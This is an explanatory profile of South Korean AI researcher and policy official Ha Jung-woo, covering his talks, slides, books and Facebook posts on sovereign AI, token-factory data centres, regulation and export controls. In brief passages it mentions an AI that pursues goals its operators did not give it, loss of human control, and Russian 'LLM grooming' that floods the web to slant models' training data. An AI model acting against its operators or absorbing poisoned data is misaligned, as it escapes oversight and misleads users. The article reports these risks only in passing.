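# Ha Jung-woo as a public speaker and writer on AI

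## Ha Jung-woo's career and his reputation as a speaker

Ha Jung-woo (하정우) is a South Korean computer scientist who led AI research at Naver, the country's leading internet platform company, before moving into government. Since 31 August 2026 he has been standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Council, which President Lee Jae Myung chairs and which coordinates the government's AI policy. The post is equal in rank to a minister's, according to Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Before he first took office, and again in the months of 2026 when he was out of office, Ha regularly spoke at conferences, parliamentary seminars and business forums, explaining large AI models and arguing that South Korea should build its own.

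### From Naver to the presidential office

Ha earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Seoul National University in 2004 and a doctorate there in 2015. He worked as a software engineer at Samsung SDS from 2003 to 2006 and joined Naver in March 2015. He led its Clova AI Research group from January 2017 and became head of Naver AI Lab in October 2020. These dates come from the CV that 서울대학교 (Seoul National University) attached to a seminar notice in 2021. By April 2024 he was running both Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center and the Naver Future AI Center. SEMICON Korea's *Jung-Woo Ha*, a speaker biography, lists his responsibilities there as long-term research and global AI strategy.

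His standing at Naver rests largely on its foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Korean companies have called the very large ones "hyperscale AI" since about 2021, and Ha treats the two terms as equivalent in a slide deck from April 2024, 하 (2024), *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* ("The great change hyperscale AI has brought, and our response"). The deck describes training in three steps. Pre-training on hundreds of billions to trillions of words produces a general-purpose model, which Ha calls the broth. Fine-tuning, which he calls the cooking, then fits the model to a field such as finance using a few thousand to tens of thousands of good examples. Once the model is in service, the developer keeps improving it with reinforcement learning from users' feedback.

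Naver announced HyperCLOVA, its first model of this size, in May 2021. It specialised in Korean and had about 205 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. In its own report, Naver described it as the first Korean-language hyperscale model and said it was already used in search and shopping. HyperCLOVA X followed in August 2023, and Futurium's *AI for people*, a page about Naver on a European Commission website, describes it as a multilingual model with a Korean focus. Ha led the development of both, according to 김 (2026), in *하정우, 국가AI전략위 상근부위원장으로…"산적한 AI 현안 단계적 해결"*, a report for the news site ZDNet Korea. "Led" here means that he directed the work. The 2024 deck lists twenty Naver papers on language models, and Ha is first author of none of them, which is normal for the head of a laboratory.

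Korean journalists most often associate Ha with the phrase "sovereign AI", which means a country's ability to build and run AI with its own models, data, computing infrastructure and people. When Ha entered government, 비즈한국's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* explained the idea largely through culture, with the example of foreign models that call the East Sea the "Sea of Japan". Ha now defines it more broadly. In a lecture on 2 September 2026, which 최 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*, covered for the news site iNews24, he said that a model with good Korean was only part of sovereign AI, and that the concept ran from electric power to the use of AI. He added that a country should develop the capabilities it can and be able to fill the gaps with foreign partners on its own initiative. By this definition, a country may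 buy a good deal abroad and still count as sovereign.

President Lee made Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI on 15 June 2025. The post covered AI investment and infrastructure policy, and its holder reported to the president's chief of staff for policy, Korea Times noted at the time. The National AI Strategy Council followed on 8 September 2025, to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers (the "AI G3" of government speeches). Ha served as the council's executive secretary. He also chaired the meetings of the ministries' chief AI officers, who hold vice-ministerial rank, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the council's action plan. The final version, from February 2026, contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations.

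During these years the government also ran the national foundation model project, which funds Korean developers to build competitive models with domestic technology and assesses them in rounds. When Ha returned to office in August 2026, the project faced doubts about its evaluations, the future of the selected models, and their ability to compete with the best foreign ones. Ha shared at least the first doubt. He told reporters on 8 September that both rounds so far had left something to be desired, according to 안 (2026) in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*.

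Ha had been out of government for four months by then. He offered his resignation on 27 April 2026 to run for a vacant parliamentary seat in Busan (김, 2026, *하정우 AI수석, 靑 떠난다…부산 북갑 출마 임박*). He won 41.26% of the vote and lost to the independent Han Dong-hoon, who won 42.96%, according to election commission figures in NewsTomato's *한동훈, 부산 북갑 당선…"북구 발전·보수 재건 완수할 것"* (2026). The president nominated Ha as vice chair on 30 August, and he took up the post the next day.

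### How he became a public figure

The only figure on his public speaking comes from *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*, a June 2025 profile in Asia Economy (whose English edition is called The Asia Business Daily). The profile describes him as a regular guest at seminars, forums and lectures hosted by the government and the National Assembly, "sometimes attending more than 40 events a month", and as something of a "celebrity" for it. Forty a month is about two every working day, though "sometimes" means the figure describes his busiest months. The newspaper gives no source for the count, and "attending" could mean giving a keynote, sitting on a panel or going to a committee meeting, so the figure is better evidence of how busy people in the industry thought he was than of how many talks he gave.

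The same profile calls him a prominent spokesperson for the industry who carried its views to officials and did not mind criticising them. It says a minister-level official asked a conference audience in 2024 whether Ha wasn't cooler than the film actor of the same name. The coverage is friendly and dates from the week Ha got a powerful job. The newspaper, Asia Economy, had also hosted him as a lecturer at a forum it organised in October 2022, and Choi, in *[The Era of Supergiant AI] Ha Jung-woo, Head of Naver AI Lab*, covered it for the newspaper.

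Other outlets also describe him as a leading figure. The regulatory news service MLex called him South Korea's "most influential AI expert" in *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), ten months before his appointment. Korea Times called him a "vocal advocate for AI sovereignty". Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, announced him as "a pioneering figure advocating for Sovereign AI", in the English wording of AI Matters' *South Korea Appoints Naver's Ha Jung-woo as First AI Policy Chief*, though an official would be expected to praise a new colleague. An industry source in the Asia Economy profile credited him with putting sovereign AI on the policy agenda. Asia Economy's *Ha Jungwoo from Naver and Bae Kyunghoon from LG Take the Lead* reported a worry that too much attention to sovereign AI would crowd out other things. None of these accounts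 calls him an "evangelist" (전도사), though his busy speaking schedule might suggest the word.

By then he had held many advisory and civic posts. In May 2020 he joined the Public Data Strategy Committee, which sits under the prime minister. On the presidential Digital Platform Government Committee, he chaired the division for AI and data and headed a task force on hyperscale AI for public services. He also sat on the science ministry's special committee on national strategic technologies. Outside government, he co-chaired the AI Future Forum, belonged to the National Academy of Engineering of Korea, and was co-representative of a citizens' coalition for science and technology (과실연). He also ran the coalition's AI policy institute, and in that role he argued for a separate AI ministry. Naver was a technical expert for the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and Ha spoke to the press about this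 in May 2024, in Asia Economy's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*.

The government hosted events where Ha spoke and ran several of the committees he sat on, so his speaking and his appointments were probably connected, though nobody has traced a particular invitation to a particular post. He was advising the state on the public use of hyperscale AI while running a centre at a company that sold it. He was open about this, and the title page of his 2024 deck lists both his Naver and government jobs. But the slides move from the case for sovereign AI to Naver's products and its plans for selling to consumers, businesses and government, so an audience that wanted neutral advice had to separate it from the promotion of Naver.

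Part of his authority comes from research. According to the SEMICON Korea biography, he has published more than 40 papers at leading AI conferences in five years, held an adjunct post at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and served on the organising committees of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences in the field. He has continued his conference work as vice chair, and in October 2026 he announced that he would be a senior area chair for ICML 2027, as he had been for NeurIPS in 2025 and 2026. A senior area chair oversees the people who recommend which papers to accept, and may be responsible for more than a hundred submissions. The job is respected but not rare. NeurIPS 2025 had 240 senior area chairs, according to figures in *하정우 부위원장, 뉴립스 이어 ICML 심사도 맡는다* (김, 2026).

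Ha was still invited to speak after he lost the election. On 18 July 2026 he gave the closing lecture at the Korean business federation's summer forum on Jeju, which drew about 400 businesspeople, according to 김 (2026), in *하정우 "우리가 가야 할 길은 부가가치가 큰 AIDC"*. Three days later he lectured on AI and compassion to the Jogye Order, a Buddhist order, as covered in Asia Economy's *Ha Jungwoo*. On 28 August he spoke in Gwangju about AI chips and the region's future, at the invitation of a public agency for the AI industry, as 김 (2026) reported in *하정우 "에너지, AI·반도체·모빌리티, 우주산업 연결해 전남광주를 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 축으로"*. He was nominated two days later. He could therefore draw an audience without holding office, though his hosts may have invited him because he was a former presidential secretary or because he was a former Naver researcher.

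### What survives of his talks and writing

For some of Ha's talks, the only record is a notice. The US-Asia Technology Management Center's *Toward Asia's AI Capital* (2025) announces an online lecture for Stanford University in November 2025, with the date, the moderator and a paragraph on what Ha would discuss. Because the host issued it before the lecture, it can show the planned subject and intended audience but not what he said.

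Slide decks are better sources because he chose what went into them. In the April 2024 deck, a slide on Meta's Llama 3 model carries the note "last night" and a crying emoticon, so he was still editing within a day of the model's release. But the decks leave out what he said aloud, which was sometimes the main point. In one heading in the same deck, he begs the audience ("please!") to consider the truth behind foreign moves to regulate AI. The text under it gives only the training computation thresholds in the EU's AI Act and an American executive order, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively, and he left his explanation for the talk.

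Press reports preserve only parts of a speech. The account of his 2 September lecture is long, but it quotes a couple of dozen sentences at most, with the reporter's paraphrase in between, and the newsroom chose the order and the headline. English versions are also translated, often by machine. In Choi's 2022 article, the single Korean word for "hyperscale" (초거대) appears as "supergiant", "mega", "super large-scale" and "ultra-large-scale". The argument of a talk usually survives reporting and translation, but his exact phrasing may not, so it would be unwise to read much into one striking English word.

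Ha answers at more length in interviews, but the interviewer chooses the questions and an editor cuts the answers. Access also varies. MLex sells its reporting to subscribers, and its free summary quotes only two of his words, "sovereign AI". His books and columns give his full reasoning in wording he approved, so they are the most reliable evidence of what he thought at a given date. However, they become outdated quickly in this field, and he had a product to sell when he wrote columns during his Naver years.

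Ha's Facebook posts are in his own words, written quickly and usually in response to some event. Most people who read them do so in a newspaper. A week before his appointment he wrote that South Korea should lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence, and Korea Times published three sentences of the post in English. On 30 August 2026, right after his nomination was announced, he posted his thoughts on the job, and 김 (2026), in *하정우 "AI 3강 넘어 '대체불가 대한민국' 만들 것"*, used one phrase from them, an "irreplaceable" South Korea, in the headline. Excerpts lose context, but an author can rewrite or delete a Facebook post at any time, so the newspaper's excerpt may be the only text that remains unchanged.

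## Lectures, interviews and books before he joined the government

### Talks that explained the technology

Ha's early talks mainly introduced large models, using Naver's products as examples. The abstract for his 2021 seminar at Seoul National University lists AI with the computer, the internet and the mobile phone as technologies that change how people live and work. It then mentions that Naver had, by its own account, put more than a quarter of its revenue into AI-centred research for over five years. The rest of the hour was to cover research trends, HyperCLOVA and Naver's work on health care, and the abstract does not mention sovereignty.

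At the Asia Economy forum in October 2022, Ha named two techniques that had made hyperscale AI possible. With self-supervised learning, a model learns from raw data, so nobody has to supply the right answers by hand. The transformer is a network design that can handle huge amounts of text, sound and video and lets engineers stack many layers. Choi reported that Ha told the businesspeople there that a company no longer needed a separate model for each service and could try out many ideas cheaply.

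A month later, he made the same point with scores out of 100 in his slides for the Global HR Forum. An ordinary pre-trained model scores 50 on a given task, and engineers must retrain it on data for that task to reach 90 or more. A hyperscale model also starts at 50, but a user can raise its score to 80 by putting a few examples in the prompt, without changing the model. Adding a small module trained on a little data raises the score to 90 or more. The scores seem to be illustrative rather than measured, but the comparison is a good explanation of why companies were spending so much on these models.

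In another of the November slides, Ha argues that Korea needs a hyperscale model of its own for "AI sovereignty" (AI주권). He gives two reasons. OpenAI's GPT-3 did not understand Korean, and whoever owns a basic technology has power over everyone who builds on it. His example of the second is the "app toll", the commission that app stores take on sales. The second reason has lasted, but the first weakened as foreign models got better at Korean, and Ha's 2026 definition of sovereign AI goes well beyond understanding Korean.

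Ha was already making the argument in these slides, at least in outline, before ChatGPT made it popular. On one slide he urges startups to apply for free access to Naver's model before the end of November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th of that month. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025) instead traces his campaign to the wave of interest that followed ChatGPT.

A reliable record of a more technical talk by Ha at DEVIEW, Naver's developer conference, is hard to find. Kim Yuwon, the chief executive of Naver Cloud, announced HyperCLOVA X in the DEVIEW 2023 keynote, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Unveils 'HyperCLOVA X'* (2023). NAVER's *팀네이버 컨퍼런스 단 23* (2023), the programme of another company event that August, lists Ha as moderator of a panel of startup heads and his colleague Sung Nak-ho as the presenter of HyperCLOVA X.

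### The April 2024 slides and the bias loop

Ha's April 2024 deck is the fullest record of what he told audiences before he entered government. He still explains how models work, but he now also tries to persuade his audience. In an early heading, he complains that a year after ChatGPT "we" are failing to move with the times. On another slide, he presents generative AI combined with robots as a way for Korea to maintain its output while its population shrinks.

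After the broth and the cooking, Ha's picture of training has a third stage labeled "VOC", or "voice of the customer", the term Korean companies use for complaints and requests from the public. In the kitchen, this is like a restaurant adjusting a dish when diners send it back. Next to the cooking stage, Ha notes the need to work with partners who know the field. That is sound technical advice, and it was also how Naver sold the technology. A later slide divides the work of an AI project between the client, a partner firm and Naver Cloud.

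The case for sovereign AI takes up one diagram, which runs in a circle:

1. Training data carry the knowledge, history, values and social norms of the people who produced them, and a model that learns mostly from English-language data takes on an English-speaking slant.
2. Users see content with this slant again and again. Ha's example is the naming of the East Sea.
3. Users who have absorbed the slant go on to write and make things that share it.
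4. Their output becomes training data for later models, and the circle starts again.

In the slide's heading, Ha presents sovereign AI as a way to prevent cultural as well as technological and economic dependence, and to keep the world's AI diverse. He told MLex more bluntly in August 2024 that AI is "basically a projection of certain values" that come from wherever the data originate.

The first two steps are easy to believe. Ha cites no study for the third or fourth, and without them the bias would stay constant instead of growing. How fast it would grow depends on how much of the web people write under a model's influence and on how developers filter the data they collect. The argument is also somewhat at odds with his own talk of October 2022, when he cited research by Meta which found that models trained on more data were less biased and more stable. Both claims can be true if by bias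 Meta's researchers meant offensive stereotypes and Ha meant a national point of view, but he does not seem to have drawn that distinction in public.

A bigger difficulty is Ha's remedy, a model that Koreans train from scratch. By his own account, fine-tuning takes far less data than pre-training. A Korean company could therefore fine-tune a foreign model, which could fix errors such as the name of the sea. The loop is a good argument for Korean data and Korean fine-tuning, but to justify training from scratch, Ha also needs the fear of what a foreign supplier might do later.

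### Threats and regulation

The deck also has a slide on the safety and security threats from generative AI, in three groups:

- Technical limits: hallucination (confident false answers), biased content, problems that arise while an AI is planning its way through a task, and the risk that someone contaminates a model whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Deliberate misuse: fake news, interference in politics and public opinion, deception, fake social media accounts, the production of new toxic chemicals, and links to weapons of mass destruction.
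- Loss of control: anyone can easily train a model further, control is difficult, misuse does more damage, a model may gain strong influence in particular fields, and people may come to depend on AI so much that they can no longer control it.

Under all three Ha put his conclusion, that having no AI competitiveness is the greatest threat.

This is a serious list for a company speaker in early 2024, and very different from the Global HR Forum slides, which covered ethics mainly through Naver's five principles for responsible AI. His "loss of control" category is mostly about the spread of models that anyone can modify, along with human over-reliance on AI. Only the item on planning hints at an AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Naver's AI Safety Framework, which the company announced two months later, goes further and names "severe disempowerment of the human species" as a risk. The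 framework called for Naver to assess its most capable systems every three months, and again if their capabilities increased by more than six times.

Ha's list of threats is easier to defend than his decision to rank falling behind above the others. Falling behind is a danger to Korea's economy and independence, but a new toxin or a flood of fake accounts would hurt Koreans no matter which country built the model. A strong domestic industry might help with those threats, since engineers who build large models know better how to test them. But competitiveness would then be a means of dealing with the other threats, which doesn't explain why Ha ranked it above them.

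On the next slide, he begs his audience to look for the truth behind foreign regulation. He probably meant that rich countries use safety rules to compete. On another slide, he boasts that Naver had a safety team before AI safety became a worldwide "barrier" (장벽). On a map of AI geopolitics, he lists safety standards among the areas where countries both cooperate and compete. His 2025 book, *AI War 2.0*, has a section on the "shadow of hegemony" behind regulation.

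The two figures he chose do not support that suspicion very well. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties. The American executive order required developers to report to the government above 10²⁶ operations. HyperCLOVA had roughly 200 billion parameters, and the 2022 slides give a figure of 560 billion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifteenth of the European threshold. The rules would have applied to the biggest American developers first, though a Korean company trying to catch up with them would eventually have reached the European threshold.

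President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. The European threshold became law in 2024, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### The AI Basic Act and the loss of talent

Ha was less hostile to Korean legislation than his pleading slide might suggest. On 31 July 2024 he told a seminar at the National Assembly that Korea needed a basic law on AI, and he urged members to pass a bill to promote the industry and establish trust in AI. He wanted them to prepare it carefully, and since a good law would take time, he said they should meanwhile pursue two narrower bills separately, one to promote the industry and one to spread AI literacy. According to Asia Economy's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*, he also argued that AI had gone from a contest between companies to one between nations, and was now a matter of national security.

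In the MLex interview three weeks later, Ha was clearer about his priorities, saying parliament should pass the narrower laws first instead of spending its time and energy on an all-encompassing one. He accepted that the EU's AI Act would be a benchmark for other countries but warned against modelling Korea's rules on it, because Korea's social, historical, political, legal and cultural situation was "completely different". He did not say, at least in the published interview, which European provisions would fail in Korea or why.

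Parliament did not follow Ha's advice on the order of legislation. In December 2024 it passed a single AI Basic Act that both supported the industry and imposed duties on developers. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, when Ha was the president's AI secretary. He had asked for a law that combined promotion of AI with trust in it, so he was not an opponent of the Act. He mainly doubted that such a law could be passed quickly.

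He also complained to MLex that France, Germany, Japan and Canada were putting together support worth billions of dollars while Korea was unable or unwilling to invest directly. He said nobody had asked for his opinion during preparations for the presidential AI committee of the time. Korea had started training AI specialists as early as 2019, faster than most countries, he said, "but they are leaving the country". According to *AI War 2.0*, nearly all the best new PhDs from KAIST, the country's leading science university, and Seoul National University go abroad, mostly to the United States, for better pay, stronger colleagues and free use of the chips that large models need.

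### *AI War* and *AI War 2.0*

Both of Ha's books are conversations with Han Sang-ki, who studied AI in the 1980s and is one of Korea's first generation of AI researchers. Han asks the questions and Ha mostly answers them, but published extracts do not identify the speaker, so it is safer to credit the views in them to the book than to Ha alone. Signed newspaper columns by Ha from these years are hard to trace, which leaves the books as his main long-form writing.

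*AI War* came out in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT. Much of it covers Korean industries, from finance and medicine to farming and defence, with one chapter on AI sovereignty and another on Naver. The book places Korea between sixth and tenth in the world for AI overall but in the top two or three for hyperscale AI. It argues that only the United States, China, South Korea and Israel had such models, and that Israel lacked an ecosystem around its own. Rankings like this depend on what is counted. The book says that no European country had its own large language model, yet Ha's 2024 deck includes BLOOM, which a French-led international project produced in 2022.

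The sovereignty argument in *AI War* is more about data than culture. ChatGPT had just begun to connect to outside services through plugins, and *AI War* warns that these would become a "black hole" for personal information, drawing Koreans' data abroad unless the country had a competitive system of its own. The book also calls energy use as important a problem as hallucination and says the industry's reliance on Nvidia's expensive chips is unsustainable. Ha had therefore already raised concerns about power and chips in 2023, before his later remarks on them.

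The book is cautious on catastrophic risk. One passage describes the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where geneticists agreed to halt work on recombinant DNA until they had guidelines. The speaker says it is not yet known whether AI is as dangerous, and "we will wait and see". He suggests checking whether developers follow existing principles and privacy rules.

*AI War 2.0* appeared on 30 June 2025, two weeks after Ha took office, and the publisher marketed it as a guide to what the new secretary would do. Its proposals include an AI data centre, a national institute for superintelligence research and a ministry for AI and digital innovation. The book uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Ha argues that if AGI arrives within three to five years, a country that secures it independently will have more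 power and influence than a nuclear-armed state.

The second book covers risk in far more detail. The authors discuss Anthropic's decision to release Claude 4 under stricter protections, known as ASL-3, after a test in which the model improved people's plans for acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53. They expect louder calls for governments or international bodies, instead of companies, to manage how people use such systems. They worry about teenagers who prefer AI to human company. They also describe "LLM grooming", in which Russian operators put millions of favourable articles online for models to learn from. This is the closest Ha's published work comes to evidence for the bias loop, although the example involves deliberate propaganda and the loop is supposed to occur without it.

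### Naver's interest, and the case for smaller models

Ha argued for sovereign AI while his employer, Naver, was selling it. Critics dismissed the idea as "marketing jargon", and The Diplomat reports that they grew more suspicious when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also took it up, since every national project would need his company's chips. The day before MLex published its interview with Ha, NAVER Cloud published *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (2024), in which it offers HyperCLOVA X to countries that lack the means to build their own models. NAVER Cloud's *GTC 2025 highlights* (2025) describes how Kim Yuwon presented the company's sovereign AI business at an Nvidia conference in California the following spring.

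A commercial motive does not make an argument false, but the company's post conflicts with Ha's position. In it, NAVER Cloud argues that a country's AI sovereignty should depend on whether the models it uses reflect its norms and support its growth, not on whether it can develop AI with local technology. That definition suits a company with models to export. Under it, Korea could count a well-adapted American model as sovereign, which is the outcome Ha warned against.

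Kim Myung-joo, who headed the International Association for Artificial Intelligence Ethics, made a friendlier version of the criticism in August 2024. In Asia Economy's *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage*, Kim called sovereign AI the right strategy for Naver but was uncomfortable that Naver had raised it rather than the government, because it could sound like a request for help. Kim said Korea would have a domestic monopoly if Naver were the only survivor, and wanted the state to fund a consortium.

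Ha does not seem to have answered the marketing charge directly. His best indirect answer is that a state should not entrust critical systems for diplomacy or defence to foreign firms, an argument that holds whichever Korean company does the work. He may have agreed with Kim about monopoly. Haebom's undated blog post *AI sovereignty?* quotes a "CEO Ha" who wants Naver, Kakao, SKT and KT to build a competitive ecosystem together. Judging by the argument, this is probably Ha Jung-woo.

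The other objection comes from startup founders, many of whom think Korea has already lost the race to build the biggest models and cannot afford to keep competing. They think the money is in specialised tools for medicine, law or finance, which they can build cheaply on models rented from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the Haebom post, an engineer called "CTO Kim" says small models trained on plenty of data now perform about as well as large ones. Even NAVER Cloud expected relatively small models that were strong in the local language to match global models at lower cost.

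Ha's kitchen analogy partly answers this, since a specialised model is usually built from someone's general one. The startups are content to buy the general model, the "broth", but "CEO Ha" points to app-store fees and argues that foreign companies may promise good service now, but nobody can be sure of it once they own the market. The strength of this argument depends on the number of sellers. The app-store market had only two, whereas Ha's November 2022 slides described startups choosing among several suppliers of hyperscale AI, and by 2024 startups could also download Meta's Llama 3 and run it themselves. *AI War 2.0* warns against relying too heavily on such "open" models. It notes that they usually come as finished weights with some of the code, and that executives who assume they can easily build on them are often mistaken.

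## Facebook posts, speeches and lectures since June 2025

When Ha joined the government in June 2025, his best argument for training a Korean model from scratch still relied on a guess about what foreign suppliers might do. A year later, the American government placed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls after 18 days. Ha had left office by then, and he soon began discussing the episode in his lectures.

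### From Stanford to Jeju

While he was presidential secretary, Ha also presented Korean policy to foreign audiences. The US-Asia Technology Management Center advertised his Stanford lecture of 11 November 2025 as an account of how Korea was positioning itself as Asia's AI hub, with public trust and global collaboration alongside sovereign AI. The biography in the notice lists a safety framework for HyperCLOVA X and a benchmark for Korean language understanding among his projects. The centre normally posts seminar recordings online within three business days, so readers can check what he said in the recording.

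On 16 June 2026, soon after losing the election, Ha lectured on Jeju for the incoming governor's transition committee and called the island the best place for an AI-based ecosystem, iNews24 reported. In Gwangju on 28 August, he said he wanted to combine the city's AI and vehicle industries with neighbouring South Jeolla's energy and make the region an axis of the global AI supply chain, according to 김. Speakers usually praise the places they visit, so neither talk is strong evidence of where he would spend public money.

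In a lecture to the business federation's forum on 18 July, Ha said governments were moving to manage AI as a strategic asset, as they had once managed nuclear weapons, according to the Financial News. He expected export controls on powerful models from now on, and concluded that a country needs at least one excellent AI of its own. He said Korea's strengths were its memory chips and the data its manufacturers hold. To support his point about memory chips, he quoted a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Singularity is Memory", and explained the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses humans. Altman may have meant AI systems that remember things rather than memory chips, though such systems would need a lot of those chips.

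Two days later, at a seminar of the National AI Strategy Council, Samsung Electronics vice president Lee Yoon-soo was less sure that memory chips give Korea leverage. He said that Nvidia and other big companies had set the terms and that Korea had joined as a supplier of some of the parts, 안 reported. Korea can hurt its customers by withholding memory, but it would lose the sales, and it has little say in how they design their systems. Ha's broad definition of sovereign AI suggests that he would agree with Lee that memory alone is not enough.

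### Data centres as token factories

The idea Ha repeated most often that summer was that an AI data centre is a factory for tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. The factory takes in electricity and water, and chips called GPUs run models on data. It can produce a paragraph, an image, program code or a series of movements for a robot in a shipyard. Ha cares most about the robot movements, because Korea already has the shipyards and car plants.

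Before Ha put it this way, Yoo Young-sang, who chairs the SK conglomerate's AI committee, called on 2 July for Korea to become a "token exporter", according to 정 (2026), in *유영상 SK AI위원장 "韓 반도체 넘어 '토큰' 수출국 돼야 AI 3강 가능해"*. SK makes memory chips, and a country with many token factories would buy a lot of them. Ha's term is "intelligence exporter" (지능 수출국), and he puts more emphasis on who uses the output.

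Ha told the Jogye Order on 21 July that local governments were competing to attract data centres by offering cheap electricity and land, but that little of the added value reaches Korean industry if a centre only runs the services of foreign platforms. Asia Economy also reported his warning that a country without its own models, or the skill to operate data centres, will keep paying usage fees to those platforms. At the business forum, Kim reported, Ha had said that the big technology companies were working to lower the price per token and that he wanted Korea to run data centres that create high added value at low cost. He looks for value in specialised tokens because competing with companies of that size to sell ordinary ones would be a poor business.

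In his lecture of 2 September, his first outside the council as vice chair, Ha turned this into conditions for public support. He said the state and local governments should help data centre operators with power, water, land, tax breaks and lighter regulation. In return, operators should install Korean AI chips and servers, hire local people, and give schools, start-ups and research institutes cheap computing. He also wanted plans for reusing waste heat and keeping the local grid stable. He admitted that a data centre itself employs few people. 최 reported that Ha wanted the centres by 2029 so that Korea could attract demand from the United States and elsewhere.

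Ha wanted Korea to supply the tokens that move robots in shipyards and car factories all over the world. He called for large investments in undersea cables to carry them, comparing the present ones to an unpaved road with one or two lanes. But he also said in the lecture that robots need data centres close by because they cannot wait long for an answer, and in the reported parts he did not address the difficulty this creates for the export plan. Seoul and Los Angeles are about 9,600 km apart, and light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip takes almost a tenth of a second, not counting the model's computing time. That is fast enough for planning a day's work in a factory but too slow for catching a slipping part. For the fast tasks, Korea would have to export the models, or small data centres to run them, and the cables would matter less.

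The other uncertainty is demand. A company that rents out buildings gets paid whether or not its tenants' machines are busy, but one that makes tokens has to find buyers. ZDNet Korea reported in a headline on 1 October that 70% of government-supported GPUs were below 50% utilisation. Ha argued for making tokens instead of renting out buildings, which means taking on more risk in the hope of a larger return, but he talked mostly about the return.

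### Ethics from Buddhist ideas

The second half of the Jogye lecture is the most unusual thing Ha has said about AI ethics. His audience included the order's administrative staff, and he took four ideas they knew well and applied each to AI:

- Dependent arising (연기) is the teaching that things come about through many conditions together. An AI's output likewise comes from the data, the design, what the user typed and other factors.
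- Impermanence (무상) means that nothing stays as it is. AI changes fast, so people must keep updating it and checking its results.
- Karma ties acts to their consequences. Someone must therefore answer for the choice of data, the design and the results of use.
- Compassion gives the aim, which is to design and use generative AI so that it relieves suffering.

Impermanence is the most practical of these ideas. A safety test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test, and Naver's own 2024 framework already called for repeated assessments. The other ideas leave harder questions open. If an outcome has many causes, the engineer, the company and the user can each blame the others. Karma implies that all of them should take responsibility, but it gives a court no way to divide it. The goal of relieving suffering also offers little guidance when a system relieves one person's suffering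 and adds to another's.

Ha told the order that AI is neither good nor evil in itself, and that what counts is the data it learns from and how people use it. This covers misuse and bias, but not an AI that pursues a goal nobody gave it, a danger he had at least touched on in his 2024 slides.

He also suggested that the order digitise its scriptures and its monks' sermons and use them to train a specialised version of a government-backed foundation model, which could teach doctrine and offer emotional care. Such a chatbot might do better than a commercial AI companion, but the worry in *AI War 2.0* about young people who prefer AI to human company applies to it too. The order's president, the Venerable Jinwoo, replied that AI was part of the flow of civilisation and that people should use it to benefit themselves and others.

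### "Irreplaceable" Korea and the export controls

In his Facebook post of 30 August, Ha wrote that Korea should go beyond the AI G3 goal and become a country that the global AI supply chain could not do without. He listed four strengths: memory chips, frontier AI ranked roughly third, a manufacturing base suited to robots, and experience in running a power grid. President Lee had used the slogan before Ha did, and in a phone call with 김, Ha credited him with stressing it on a visit to San Francisco.

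"Irreplaceable" is in one respect a better goal than a rank, because it gives other countries a reason to keep trading with Korea. But Korea could reach that goal with memory chips alone, without a frontier model. Ha wants a frontier model because, he argued, AI had become a matter of national security. He gave two examples, the export controls and OpenAI's decision to pause development of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, and concluded from them that Korea had a lot to do. Others might have read the OpenAI example as a reason for everyone to be more careful.

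He also promised to clear the backlog from a leadership gap of more than four months. His own resignation had helped to open it.

At his first press conference, on 31 August, Ha argued that export controls on the best models could return at any time and that unequal access to those models "could cause gaps in national capabilities". Korea therefore had to keep its own ability to make frontier models, through the national foundation model project or some other way, Korea Times reported. Two days later, he cited scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, to show how much was at stake. The best models had scored under 10 points out of 100 at the end of 2024, he said, and now scored 50 to 60.

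This argument is stronger than the 2024 one about the bias loop. Unlike his comparison with app stores, it holds even when many American companies sell good models, because the US government has authority over all of them and a customer cannot escape its export controls by switching companies.

It is weaker evidence of what Korea should build. A hospital or bank that has gone 18 days without two particular models mainly needs a substitute good enough to keep working. For many purposes a downloaded open model would do, and no government can take it back. Korean developers also train their models on Nvidia's chips, so Washington could stop them at that stage by restricting the chips. Ha's plans for Korean AI chips are meant to reduce that risk, though he said on 8 September that the companies designing them needed to bring products to market faster.

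Lee Ki-min, a professor at KAIST, had made a more modest version of the same argument at the council's July seminar. He cited the controls on Anthropic and warned against giving up model development to concentrate on memory. He said Korea should keep the ability to develop good models even if it could not make a frontier model right away. What happened in June supports Lee's version better than Ha's, because a good model that was always available would have been enough to get through the 18 days.

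Ha's first speeches in office were otherwise mostly about organisation. The Segye Ilbo reported that his inaugural address called for the council to be at the centre of national AI governance. According to Jie (2026), in *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, he told reporters that the council had to move from strategy to "results that people can actually feel". On 8 September he said the years until at least 2030 were a "golden time" for AI. He argued that only the United States and China could leave the race to private companies, and that even their governments helped. He said the Korean state should therefore provide laws, institutions and money, while companies did the research and took the product to market.

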